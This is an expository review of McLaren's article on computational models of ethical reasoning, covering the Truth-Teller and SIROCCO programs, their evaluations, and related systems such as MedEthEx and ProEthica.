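# Bruce McLaren's "Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning"

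## The article and the problem it addresses

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that reason about ethics or act ethically. Computer scientists and philosophers began to treat it as a distinct field in the mid-2000s, and Bruce McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) is one of its early texts. McLaren asked what makes ethics so hard for a computer and looked at what researchers had built despite the difficulty. He described a few programs briefly and two from his own research at length. Truth-Teller compares a pair of ethical dilemmas and describes their main similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes a single dilemma and retrieves past cases and ethical principles that might be relevant to it.

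McLaren completed his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh in 1999 under Kevin Ashley, a specialist in computer models of legal argument. He joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and has since worked mostly on AI for education, including tutoring software, learning games and tools for classroom discussion.

### Three versions of the text

The first version of the article was "Lessons in Machine Ethics from the Perspective of Two Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning", a paper for a 2005 symposium on machine ethics hosted by AAAI, the scholarly society for AI research (AAAI, 2005). In it, McLaren described both programs, drew lessons from building and testing them, and laid out a plan for an ethics tutor based on one of them. The nine-page article appeared in the July/August 2006 issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a special issue on machine ethics. Anderson and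 Anderson (2011) published an updated version as chapter 17 of the collection *Machine Ethics*.

The two later versions open almost identically. McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) presents the same difficulties in the same order, with the same philosophers as examples. Its wording is more formal than the magazine version's, with no contractions and "How do you take" changed to "How does one take". Three items in the chapter's reference list date from after 2006. One is a design for an ethics decision aid by other researchers. The other two are McLaren's own papers on education, one from 2009 on recognizing creative turns in students' online discussions and one from 2011 on whether polite tutoring software helps pupils learn. The update seems to have drawn on his classroom research, since the list contains no new ethics program of his.

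### Why ethics is hard to compute

McLaren begins by asking how machines can support "or, even more significantly, replace" humans in ethical reasoning. He concludes that they should support humans rather than replace them, but first gives reasons to think that either task is about as hard as any in AI.

McLaren starts with the principles, which are abstract and hard to apply by formal deduction. He concludes that first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some" objects of a kind, is not applicable. This is his most technical and most disputable claim, and it is examined more closely below.

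The next problem is that philosophers don't all agree on which ethical theory is best. McLaren lists Aristotle's theory of virtue, Kant's ethics of respect for persons, the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill (which judges conduct by the happiness it produces), and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, each of which binds a person unless a weightier duty overrides it. A programmer who builds one of these theories into a machine therefore takes a side, but a hospital ethics committee is in the same position and still gives advice. The disagreement is a bigger obstacle for a machine that must issue verdicts than for one that sets out considerations for someone else to weigh.

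Even after choosing an ethical theory, a programmer will find it hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. To program Bentham's theory, the programmer has to supply a list of whose happiness counts, a number for each person's share of it, and a point in the future at which to stop following the consequences. Ross's theory lacks a rule for when one duty outweighs another. All computer models simplify, and weather models are useful anyway. But forecasters can check a weather model against the next day's weather, while ethics has no such check that everyone accepts.

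The last difficulty is that people bring widely varying premises and beliefs to ethical decisions. These are not fully understood and are often tied to religion. A study from McLaren's old university illustrates this variety. Ashley and Keefer (1996), in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, gave fourteen high school students and six graduate students of medical ethics twelve dilemmas about disclosing information. In one, a Dr. Lewis must decide whether to report a more serious condition than his elderly patient with hypertension has. He believes she needs more than three days in hospital, away from her demanding family, but Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, will pay for only three.

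One graduate student answered no, because it would cheat everyone who pays for the system and a difficult family is a matter for social services. Another said that Dr. Lewis should first look for a free-care fund, a nursing home, or a different but correct diagnosis that carried longer coverage. If all of that failed, and he thought a longer stay was in the patient's medical interest, he should file the false report and explain to her why. Two people in the same graduate program thus gave incompatible advice. Ashley and Keefer classed the first answer as applying a decisive general principle and the second as reasoning from the obligations of a role. Another pattern, appealing to consequences, was especially common among the high school students. These results were preliminary and came from twenty people, whose answers the researchers sorted into categories they had drawn up themselves. Even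 so, they raise the question of which humans to copy when programming "human" ethical reasoning.

### Does the first difficulty rule out logic?

McLaren writes that abstract principles are ones "you can't easily apply in a formal, deductive fashion". From this he infers that the logician's tools "aren't applicable", which is a much stronger claim.

Take the simplest possible deduction about Dr. Lewis:

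- Every false report to an insurer is wrong: ∀x (FalseReport(x) → Wrong(x)).
- This report, r, would be false: FalseReport(r).
- Therefore it would be wrong: Wrong(r).

The inference is valid, but it does not fit the second student's answer, because that student would drop the conclusion on learning that the patient has no other way to get adequate care. Classical first-order logic does not permit this because it is monotonic, which means that if a set of premises Γ proves a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any extra premise ψ still proves φ. The programmer could write the exception into the rule, but the next patient may require another. Someone must also decide what counts as "false" when a diagnosis is a matter of judgment.

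This is a good argument against deduction from a short list of flat rules, but it fails against logic in general. Logicians had been developing nonmonotonic systems, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, for decades before 2006. There are also logics made for ethical vocabulary. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), the article after McLaren's in the same issue, uses one. It proposes that a robot should perform an action only if the robot can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello implemented and demonstrated the approach.

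Their proposal does not resolve McLaren's worry, though. The proof shows that an action is permissible under a particular code, but humans have to select that code, and philosophers disagree about which one to select. The proof also starts from a formal description of the situation, which a person or another program has to produce from the messy facts. Bringsjord and colleagues show that a machine can reason deductively about ethics once the code and the description are in place. McLaren's claim is easier to defend if it is about selecting the code and producing the description.

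He had put the point more carefully a decade earlier. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) called practical ethics, like law, a "weak analytic domain", where people must give arguments to justify their decisions but no formal proof can derive the correct answer. That version still allows logic to be used for storing and manipulating knowledge. Truth-Teller relied on logic in this way, since McLaren and Ashley wrote its case descriptions in LOOM, a knowledge-representation language based on description logic.

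### Reasoning from cases

If answers cannot be deduced from principles, one alternative is to start from cases. Case-based reasoning is an AI method that handles a new problem by finding and comparing similar past cases. Law was a natural place to try it, because lawyers argue partly by likening a client's situation to decided or hypothetical cases and by distinguishing it from precedents that hurt their side. Ashley had worked on such programs before he and McLaren turned to ethics.

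Ethics has a similar tradition called casuistry, which judges a problem by comparing it with clear or already decided cases. The word had long been a term of abuse for clever excuse-making when the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the practice in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. They contrasted it with ethics modeled on geometry, which deduces conclusions from universal premises. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen describes the central step. The ethicist places a new case in a series of similar ones, and judges it guided by its similarities to and differences from a paradigm case, where the right answer is plain. Jonsen also held that the series can shift over time, since unprecedented circumstances may turn a marginal case into a new paradigm.

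For a programmer this is still rather loose. The medical ethicist Carson Strong had offered something closer to a recipe in 1988, and McLaren and Ashley took it as a starting point. It has five steps:

1. Identify the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation. (A middle-level principle is narrower than a whole moral theory; "doctors should be honest with those who pay for care" would be one.)
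2. Identify the courses of action open to the person.
3. Identify the factors, meaning the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ from one another.
4. For each course of action, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that action would be justified, along with the principle that justifies it.
5. Compare the problem with the paradigms and determine which it is closest to, going by the morally relevant factors present.

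In Dr. Lewis's problem, for example, the duties are care for the patient and honesty toward Medicare, and the options are to report truthfully, to exaggerate, or to find her a bed some other way. The factors might include how badly she would fare at home and whether a bed is available some other way. A paradigm for exaggeration could be a patient who will die if discharged and has nowhere else to go, with the duty to protect life as the justification. A paradigm for truthful reporting could be a patient who would merely enjoy a longer stay. The actual patient falls somewhere between them. The second graduate student's answer depended mostly on one factor, whether anything else could be done for the patient.

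The difficulty is now in deciding which paradigm the problem is "closest to". A program could pick the paradigm that shares the most factors with the problem, but then a minor inconvenience would count as much as a danger to life. If the programmer weights the factors, the weights must be justified, and the dispute about principles returns on a smaller scale. The description of the case matters just as much. Ashley and Keefer say that in the casuistic approach, the choice of an action follows from getting the right description and interpretation of the dilemma, so whoever writes the description for the computer has already done part of the moral reasoning.

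McLaren and Ashley were interested in the comparison because it requires a program to compare a problem with a paradigm in terms of underlying principles, reasons and actions, and to consider the problem's particular circumstances when deciding which of several conflicting reasons should prevail. In their view, existing case-based programs had done neither. They noted that people find this hard too, since it means combining very abstract knowledge with very specific facts. They did not claim to have automated Strong's whole procedure. Truth-Teller makes only the kind of comparison needed for the fifth step.

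Whether skilled people reason in Strong's way is a separate question. Ashley and Keefer associated experience with the second graduate student's role-based approach, which they said was not strictly a case-based strategy. But they thought studying cases was a uniquely good way to teach the skills it requires. Their view supports using cases to teach more directly than it supports casuistry as a description of how experts think.

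### The other programs

Most of the other systems cited in the 2011 chapter only help a person to think. PETE, a tutor that Ilya Goldin, Ashley and Rosa Pinkus introduced in 2001, takes a student step by step through preparing an ethics case for class discussion. An earlier CD-ROM from Carnegie Mellon presents the case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who asked to be allowed to die and whose doctors treated him against his will. The student has to work out what should have happened. Russell Robbins and William Wallace designed a decision aid for people working through an ethical problem. It consists of several software agents, which are small programs with separate roles.

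The exception is MedEthEx, an adviser for health care workers that computes which action is right. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built it. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), published in the same special issue as McLaren's article, they admitted that computing people's ethical beliefs "might seem impossible", but they thought it essential to try, in part to prevent harmful behavior by increasingly autonomous machines.

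Anderson and colleagues' method combines cases with logic. It takes its duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard framework in medical ethics, and each duty is prima facie in Ross's sense. The program learns a rule for deciding between conflicting duties from ethicists' judgments about particular dilemmas. It does this by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Anderson and colleagues tested the program on one type of dilemma, with three duties and 18 possible combinations of them. Four training cases were enough for it to produce a principle that covered the other 14.

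MedEthEx shows that a machine can extract a usable ethical rule from very few examples, which is more than McLaren's remarks about logic suggest. But its domain is closed and has only 18 combinations, and a person must first do the hard part of a real consultation, deciding how far each option would satisfy or violate each duty. The aim of MedEthEx has dated less than its scale. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey of the field, is about integrating ethical considerations into machines' own decision making, which is the "replace" half of McLaren's opening question.

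## Truth-Teller: comparing two dilemmas about honesty

Truth-Teller compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. For each pair, it looks for reasons that apply in both cases, reasons that apply in both but more strongly in one, and reasons that apply in only one. Unlike MedEthEx, it does not compute which action is right.

McLaren and Ashley illustrate Truth-Teller with two dilemmas. In the first, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, has a client who needs a complex legal transaction of a kind he has never handled. He must decide whether to tell the client about his inexperience. In the second, Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over age, and must decide whether to ignore this.

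### What goes into the program

Truth-Teller cannot read these stories, so someone has to code each one by hand as a network of symbols that records the people involved, their relationships, the actions open to the main character and the reasons for each action. The people fall into fixed roles. Terry is the "truth teller", the league authority is the "truth receiver", and Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams are "affected others".

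One possible action is always to tell the truth, and another is always some way of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent. Some cases include a further option. Rick, for example, knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first. Victor and Terry have no such option and must choose between disclosure and silence. Their coded reasons are as follows:

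| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know of a professional's inexperience; avoiding unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting an example of honesty for children; fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game |
| For keeping silent | Financial gain; professional status | Competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie emotional distress |

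Some of these reasons are selfish. McLaren and Ashley included them deliberately, because they wanted the program to distinguish selfish reasons from selfless ones.

The program also has two hierarchies that apply to every case. One contains about 80 relationships, including family, commercial and acquaintance ties, and groups them under more abstract types such as high trust, minimal trust and authority, so the program can treat the bond between a lawyer and a client as one of high trust. McLaren and Ashley based the other, a hierarchy of reasons, on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Its top-level reasons are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm, and every more specific reason falls under one of these four. Each reason is also labeled by how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether it is principled, meaning that an ethical principle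 supports it.

Before the program starts, the coder decides, for instance, that Sammie's distress is a reason for silence and that Victor would gain only money and status from silence. Most machine ethics systems depend on similar preparation. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) reports that only 27% of the systems surveyed processed their input automatically.

### Alignment and qualification

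The program works in four phases. In the first, alignment, it matches the reasons, relationships and actions of the two cases. Identical reasons match directly, and different reasons can match at a higher level of the hierarchy. For example, the client's two rights to disclosure and the rules of a children's baseball league all fall under fairness, so the program links these three reasons as an "abstract" match. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

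In the second phase, qualification, the program works out what makes each reason more or less important. It begins with each case on its own. These are its labels for two of the reasons that it matched under fairness:

| | Victor: disclosing inexperience to the client | Terry: following the rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Average | Average |
| Trust | High | Average |
| Duty | High | Average |
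| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Yes | Yes |

Criticality is average for Victor because his story mentions no critical consequences. Trust and duty are high because he is a professional adviser, while a coach does not normally have that kind of relationship with players on other teams.

The program then compares the reasons across the two cases. McLaren and Ashley's rule is that reason X is stronger than reason Y if and only if X has higher criticality, or X has at least one stronger qualifier and none that is weaker. The qualifiers are trust, duty, altruism and principle. In symbols, with c for criticality and q for any of the four qualifiers:

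X is stronger than Y ⇔ c(X) > c(Y), or [q(X) > q(Y) for some q, and q(X) ≥ q(Y) for every q]

Victor's reason is stronger under this rule because it is equally critical, involves more trust and duty, and is no less altruistic or principled.

The rule is a modest answer to the problem of weighting in Strong's procedure. It needs no numbers for weighing trust against altruism, because it never trades one against the other. If one reason involves more trust but is selfish, and another involves less trust but is altruistic, and both are equally critical, neither is stronger. As a result, the rule gives no answer in many of the conflicts where a person would most want one. McLaren and Ashley did make one judgment about weight, which is that a more critical reason is always stronger, however poor its other labels are.

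The rule's wording also allows a contradiction. If X is more critical than Y but Y has better qualifiers, then read literally, the first half of the rule makes X stronger and the second half makes Y stronger. The second half was presumably meant only for reasons of equal criticality, which would remove the contradiction. This problem doesn't affect Victor and Terry's comparison.

### Marshaling and interpretation

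By now the program has more material than a reader would want. In the third phase, marshaling, it selects what to present, and first assigns the pair to one of five "comparison contexts":

| Comparison context | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons | The cases share reasons, identical or abstract, both for telling the truth and for not telling it |
| Comparable dilemmas, similar criticality | The possible consequences are critical in both cases |
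| Comparable reasons | The cases share reasons for one of the two actions but not for both |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different reasons | The cases share no similar reasons for the same action |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality | The possible consequences are much more critical in one case |

The context determines which points come first in the text and which serve as contrast. Victor and Terry's dilemmas belong to the first context because they share fairness as a reason to speak and benefit as a reason to keep silent. For such pairs, the program starts with the similarities and then collects anything that supports arguing that one person has the stronger case for honesty. A shared reason can appear in both parts. For example, fairness applies to both Victor and Terry, but it counts for more in Victor's case.

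The last phase, interpretation, turns the selection into English. The program follows a path through an augmented transition network, a kind of diagram of permitted steps that linguists and programmers have used to analyze and generate sentences. Each context has its own part of the network, and each step produces roughly one sentence. The prose is stiff (Victor and Terry "abstractly share" reasons) but clear enough for a reader with no technical background.

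After the similarities, the text about Victor and Terry gives one argument that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth, which is the higher trust and duty between lawyer and client. It gives four for Terry:

1. Telling the truth would set an example of honesty for the children.
2. The benefit of silence is weaker in his case, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
3. His reasons for telling the truth are all principled, while Victor's are not.
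4. His reasons for telling the truth are all altruistic, while Victor has a selfish one.

The last two arguments are odd. Both depend on a single item in Victor's coding, the goodwill that honesty might earn him. If the coder deleted it, both advantages for Terry would disappear, and Victor's case for honesty would look better by comparison even though he would have one fewer reason to be honest. The program does not separate how pure a person's motives are from how much reason the person has to act. A selfish reason to tell the truth may earn Victor no moral credit, but it hardly weakens the case for telling it.

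The text about Victor and Terry contains no conclusion about whose case is stronger overall or what either of them should do. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, writes that Truth-Teller avoids moral judgments, while Tolmeijer et al. put it among systems that judge a situation and leave the action to a human. The text fits Goodall's description better, since it contains judgments about the strength of particular reasons but none about the right action.

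### Victor and the murderer's question

Truth-Teller's output changes considerably when the second case is Josh's. Josh meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper as a murderer at large who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbor, and the man asks where she lives.

The program assigns this pair to the fifth context, for dilemmas that are incomparable because they differ in criticality. Its text therefore begins by stating that the two dilemmas are hard to compare because the consequences of Josh's decision are "life critical". It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy's life and the distress that her murder would cause her family. Then it lists Victor's six reasons, four for disclosure and two for silence, and describes them as far less critical. It does not argue that either man has a better case for honesty than the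 other.

This response is sensible and would be of some use in casuistry. Josh's dilemma is a natural paradigm of justified concealment. If Victor were looking for a precedent for keeping quiet, he could use the comparison to see that Josh's situation is too different from his own to help, though he would have to draw that conclusion himself.

But the change of approach depends on the criticality labels. Victor's reasons have average criticality because his two-sentence story does not mention what might happen if the transaction went wrong. If the story had said the client could lose a home, a coder might have labeled the reasons differently, and the program might have treated the cases as more alike. Truth-Teller is sensitive to context in the sense that it responds to differences someone has already noticed and coded.

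### The 1995 evaluation

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's work. Many builders of ethical machines have done less, since more than half of the papers Tolmeijer et al. surveyed had only an informal evaluation or none. But some of the five ethicists had ties to the project. The people McLaren and Ashley thank for taking part include Carson Strong, whose procedure was their starting point, and Matt Keefer, Ashley's co-author on the study of students' ethical reasoning.

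The first test used 22 texts. Truth-Teller generated 20 of them from randomly selected pairs of cases, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor supplied the other two. The graders knew that the set contained both human and computer texts, but not how many of each or which were which. They were told to grade the texts like short answers by college undergraduates and to overlook clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance. They graded each text from 1 to 10 separately for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. A 10 for reasonableness meant "very reasonable, sophisticated", and a 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed".

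In the second test, the graders read five texts in which the program compared Victor's case with five different cases, including Terry's and Josh's. They graded these as a set. The mean scores in the two tests were:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor and five other cases | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

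The two human texts in the first test scored on average 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than the program's, but their own scores differed widely. One had the best mean scores of all 22 texts, with 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the other two measures. Given the averages, the second must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, which is lower than two of the program's texts on all three measures.

The two human texts show that the graders would give high marks to a comparison they admired, so the program's scores of around 6 reflect real shortcomings. They also show that Truth-Teller at its best could outscore a text by someone with postgraduate training. But two writers are too few to establish how well people in general do this task or how far the program is behind them, and different writers could have changed the gap a great deal. The human and computer texts were also about different pairs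 of cases, and some pairs may be easier to write about. McLaren and Ashley acknowledged both problems but considered a stricter design, with people and the program writing about the same pairs, premature for a test meant to guide further development.

Truth-Teller takes the reasons in its texts from cases that people coded for it, so its completeness score also partly reflects how thorough those people were in thinking of reasons.

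Scores were higher in the second test. Context sensitivity rose the most, by 0.9 points, and went from the lowest of the three scores to the highest. McLaren and Ashley attribute the improvement at least partly to the graders' better understanding of the task. A grader who sees Victor's case compared with Terry's in one way and with Josh's in another can tell that the program is adapting, which is hard to see from unrelated pairs. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of cases may also account for some of the improvement, since McLaren and Ashley describe only the first set of pairs as randomly selected. The second test also had no human texts for comparison.

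McLaren and Ashley judged the program "somewhat successful". In their written comments, several graders objected that it takes the facts of each case as fixed and never considers "what if" they were different. An adviser would probably want to know whether Victor could bring in a more experienced colleague, and what he should do if he could. The second graduate student approached Dr. Lewis's problem this way. McLaren and Ashley thought this kind of analysis would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people. They were considering a method from Ashley's earlier work on legal argument, which uses "factors" to vary a case.

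The graders also tended to doubt the abstract matches. One questioned the link between enhancing one's professional status and making a financial gain, which the program had connected as two ways of "producing benefit". That category is broad enough to also link Victor's fee to a winning season for Terry's team. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the hierarchy might need narrower categories in between, such as selfish benefits from a job. They also suggested that people thinking about ethical dilemmas may usually look for exact matches between reasons. If so, narrower categories would not be enough, and McLaren and Ashley would first have to work out when, if ever, an abstract match is worth pointing out.

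## SIROCCO: finding the principles and past cases that bear on a new one

Unlike Truth-Teller, which compares two dilemmas that a person has already paired, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) starts from one dilemma and finds the comparisons itself. It works in engineering ethics, searching decided cases and a written code of ethics for material that could help an engineer or a student analyze a new problem.

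Engineering has a large published record of experts applying principles to facts. Much of it comes from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The society's president appoints the Board's seven licensed members. By NSPE's count, the Board has published more than 650 reasoned opinions on ethics cases. In a typical opinion, the Board describes a short scenario about an "Engineer A", considers whether some action was ethical, and answers by citing provisions of NSPE's code of ethics and earlier opinions.

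### Defining a principle by its applications

The first duty in the code is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." An intensional definition of this duty would state the conditions under which it applies, as "divisible by two" does for even numbers. The code leaves out these conditions, including how likely or serious a danger must be and what an engineer must give up to prevent it. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) doubts that anyone could define such principles precisely enough to apply them by deduction.

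McLaren's alternative is to define a term or principle extensionally, by the instances to which people have applied it. When experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case, and these links accumulate over the years. McLaren calls this linking operationalization. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, trace the idea to their study of hundreds of professional ethics opinions.

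In Case 90-5, for example, tenants sued the owner of their apartment building to make him repair its defects. The owner's attorney hired Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A found structural defects that the suit had not mentioned, and believed they were an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The attorney told him to keep this confidential because it was part of a lawsuit, and he did.

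Two provisions of the code conflict here. Provision II.1.a requires engineers to notify their client or employer, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. Provision II.1.c forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, except where the law or the code authorizes it. The Board held, in the opinion NSPE published, that Engineer A should have told the tenants and the public authorities directly. It read the exception in II.1.c as covering dangers to public safety, and said that engineers then have both a right and a responsibility to speak.

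The Board also compared the case with two earlier ones. In Case 84-5, an engineer recommended a full-time representative on a potentially dangerous construction project, but went ahead without one when the client objected to the cost. The Board had found that this violated II.1.a. In Case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer and sent a copy of the report to the seller's real estate firm. The Board had put the client's confidentiality first. In the present case, it followed Case 84-5 and distinguished Case 82-2, much as a casuist would.

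In Case 92-6, NSPE's *Public Welfare* opinion on hazardous waste, the Board applied the same duty to different facts. Technician A sampled drums on a client's property and thought, from experience, that they probably held hazardous waste. Engineer B, the technician's supervisor, told him only to document the samples. Engineer B then told the client that the drums held "questionable material" and suggested removing them. The client had another firm take them away. The Board ruled that Engineer B should have told the client about the suspected waste and recommended an analysis.

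After these two opinions, the duty to the public covers both unsafe buildings and suspicious drums, but it required Engineer A to warn the tenants and the authorities, and Engineer B to be frank with the client. According to NSPE's records, the Board later returned to Case 92-6 in an opinion about a hazardous material processing facility, so the definition continued to grow.

However, a list of examples settles only the cases on it. The list 2, 4, 6 fits both "even numbers" and "even numbers below ten", so it does not settle whether 12 belongs. A program that defines principles by example therefore also needs a measure of similarity, which determines which new cases each principle covers. Accordingly, McLaren hypothesized only that the recorded links can help predict which principles and past cases might be relevant to a new case.

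### From a story to a list of facts

Like Truth-Teller, SIROCCO cannot read a story, so a person has to translate it into a chronological list of simple statements about who did what. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes the language for these statements as limited but expressive. The limits matter because the program can only match facts that coders have expressed in similar ways. If one coder writes that an engineer "conceals" a defect and another writes that the engineer "does not mention" it, a program that compares words will miss the resemblance. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool for entering cases, partly to make the coding more consistent.

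The order of events can change their moral meaning. Engineer A's silence counts as concealment only because it came after the inspection in which he discovered the danger.

For a decided case, the library also records how the Board tied provisions and precedents to the facts. A new problem includes only the facts, so the program has to work out by analogy which provisions and precedents are relevant and how they relate to those facts.

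### Two passes through the library

SIROCCO retrieves cases in two passes. The first is a quick comparison that picks out candidates with similar facts. McLaren and Ashley's 1999 experiment tested this pass, including how sensitive it was to the small variations in a case's description that are bound to occur when different people code the same story.

The second pass, structural mapping, is slower and stricter. It pairs the people and facts of the new case with those of a candidate case, and the pairs have to be consistent. If Engineer A corresponds to Engineer B in one fact, he should correspond to Engineer B in the others.

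Finding the best mapping by trying them all soon becomes impractical, since ten facts can pair with ten others in more than 3.6 million ways. SIROCCO uses A* search, a standard best-first method that always extends the most promising partial solution. For each partial mapping n, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the mismatches so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. The search extends whichever partial mapping has the lowest f. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete mapping to reach the front of the queue is the cheapest possible.

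Suppose that Case 92-6, about the drums, is the new problem and that the first pass has picked out Case 90-5, about the apartment building. A simplified version of the second pass might consider two mappings:

| Fact in Case 90-5 | If Engineer A corresponds to Engineer B | If Engineer A corresponds to Technician A |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A inspects a building for a client | Engineer B's firm works for a client | Technician A samples drums for a client |
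| Engineer A finds a danger to the tenants | No counterpart | Technician A thinks the drums hold hazardous waste |
| The attorney tells Engineer A to keep this confidential | No counterpart | Engineer B tells Technician A only to document the samples |
| Engineer A does not report the danger | Engineer B tells the client only of "questionable material" | No counterpart |

Suppose each fact without a counterpart adds 1 to a mapping's cost, and h is always 0. After two facts, the Engineer B mapping has a cost of 1 and the Technician A mapping has a cost of 0, so the search extends the Technician A mapping, completing it at a total cost of 1. The Engineer B mapping's cost is already 1 and cannot fall, so the search can stop with Technician A in Engineer A's role.

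This is nominally the better match, but the Board was asked about Engineer B. A coder could make the two mappings match equally well by adding that Engineer B suspected hazardous waste. The Board concluded that Engineer B did suspect it, but did not include this in its statement of the facts. The coder would have to infer what Engineer B knew, which is one of the main things an ethical analysis of the case has to establish.

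### From matched facts to suggestions

Once the program has a mapping, it can use the links recorded in the old case. In the Technician A mapping, the danger and the instruction to keep quiet both have counterparts. Those facts brought II.1.a and II.1.c into Case 90-5, so the program could suggest both provisions and Case 90-5 itself. It could also suggest the precedents that the Board discussed there, Cases 84-5 and 82-2.

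The Board's actual opinion on the drums provides a check on these suggestions. It lists nine provisions, not counting the code's preamble, and discusses two precedents, Cases 89-7 and 90-5. There are two common ways to score the match. Precision is the share of the suggestions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the program suggested:

| | Suggested | Listed or discussed by the Board | In both | Precision | Recall |
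|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 2 | 9 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| Past cases | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% |

These scores come from a single matched case, and a full library would supply more suggestions. They are also too harsh, because provision III.4, which counts as a miss, largely repeats the confidentiality rule in II.1.c.

Case 84-5 counts as an error because the Board did not mention it in Case 92-6. But the engineer in Case 84-5 gave way to a client's concern about cost, and in Case 92-6 the Board thought Engineer B's main concern was to stay on good business terms with the client. Someone analyzing the drums case would benefit from reading Case 84-5, so scoring SIROCCO by the Board's citations can penalize a useful suggestion.

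### The experiments

McLaren's 2003 tests measured how well SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases for a large set of professional ethics cases. The more informative test was an ablation experiment, which compared SIROCCO with an otherwise identical version that did not use operationalization information. The full version did better, which is good evidence that the links between principles and facts carry information that the facts alone do not.

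The other test compared SIROCCO with a full-text retrieval program, which searches the wording of documents. SIROCCO did better again. This result is harder to interpret because some of the advantage may come from the people who had already read SIROCCO's cases, picked out the important facts and put them into a common vocabulary. The comparison shows that the coders and the program together retrieve better than text search, but not that the improvement is worth the extra labor.

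The method's success also suggests that the Board applies the code with some regularity, which an extensional definition needs. If its members had cited provisions haphazardly, their past links would have been of little use for predicting relevance in new cases.

McLaren and Ashley's *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* (2011) reports a previously unpublished test in which the time order of the facts did not improve retrieval. SIROCCO used the order to help determine whether someone had violated a norm and whether two cases were alike at a deeper level. The order also helped ordinary users enter cases.

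Retrieval may be too coarse a task to benefit from information about the order of events. An engineer who conceals a danger and one who reports it promptly have acted very differently, but the same provisions and precedents are relevant to both. The order would then matter more for judging an action, which SIROCCO does not do, than for finding material about it.

### ProEthica

Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University have applied the same idea to the same Board's cases using large language models. Their system, ProEthica, is meant to assist human judgment rather than replace it. Rauch described an early version in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (2025). He noted that SIROCCO, built before today's language models existed, did not use them, and that its ontology, a formal vocabulary defining a field's concepts and the relations between them,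 was specific to engineering. Rauch's preliminary tests were encouraging, but he gave no figures.

A fuller account came the next year. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, credit McLaren's 2003 article with the approach of defining principles through specific cases. In place of a coder with a limited language, a language model reads the text and extracts nine types of component, and the ontology constrains what it may produce. A user then reviews the results. Rauch and Weber demonstrate this on the Board's Case 24-2, about the use of AI in engineering practice:

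| Pass | Components extracted | Examples | User's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | Engineer lacks AI competence | Edits 2 definitions, approves 1 new class |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | Verify AI-generated designs | Modifies 3 definitions, approves 2 new classes |
| Time | 3 events, 7 actions | Client requests AI design; engineer uses AI without verification | Adjusts 1 causal chain |

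The system then looks for conflicts among these components, such as between timely delivery and validation. It also lists five alternatives that the engineer did not pursue, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Truth-Teller's graders had found that program lacking in this kind of analysis. Finally, SIROCCO compares the case with 23 similar precedents.

ProEthica removes much of the work of coding by hand, but checking more than 130 extracted items is still a substantial task, and a tired reviewer may approve a plausible mistake. The user in the demonstration changed very little, but we can't tell from one example whether the extraction was accurate or the review was light.

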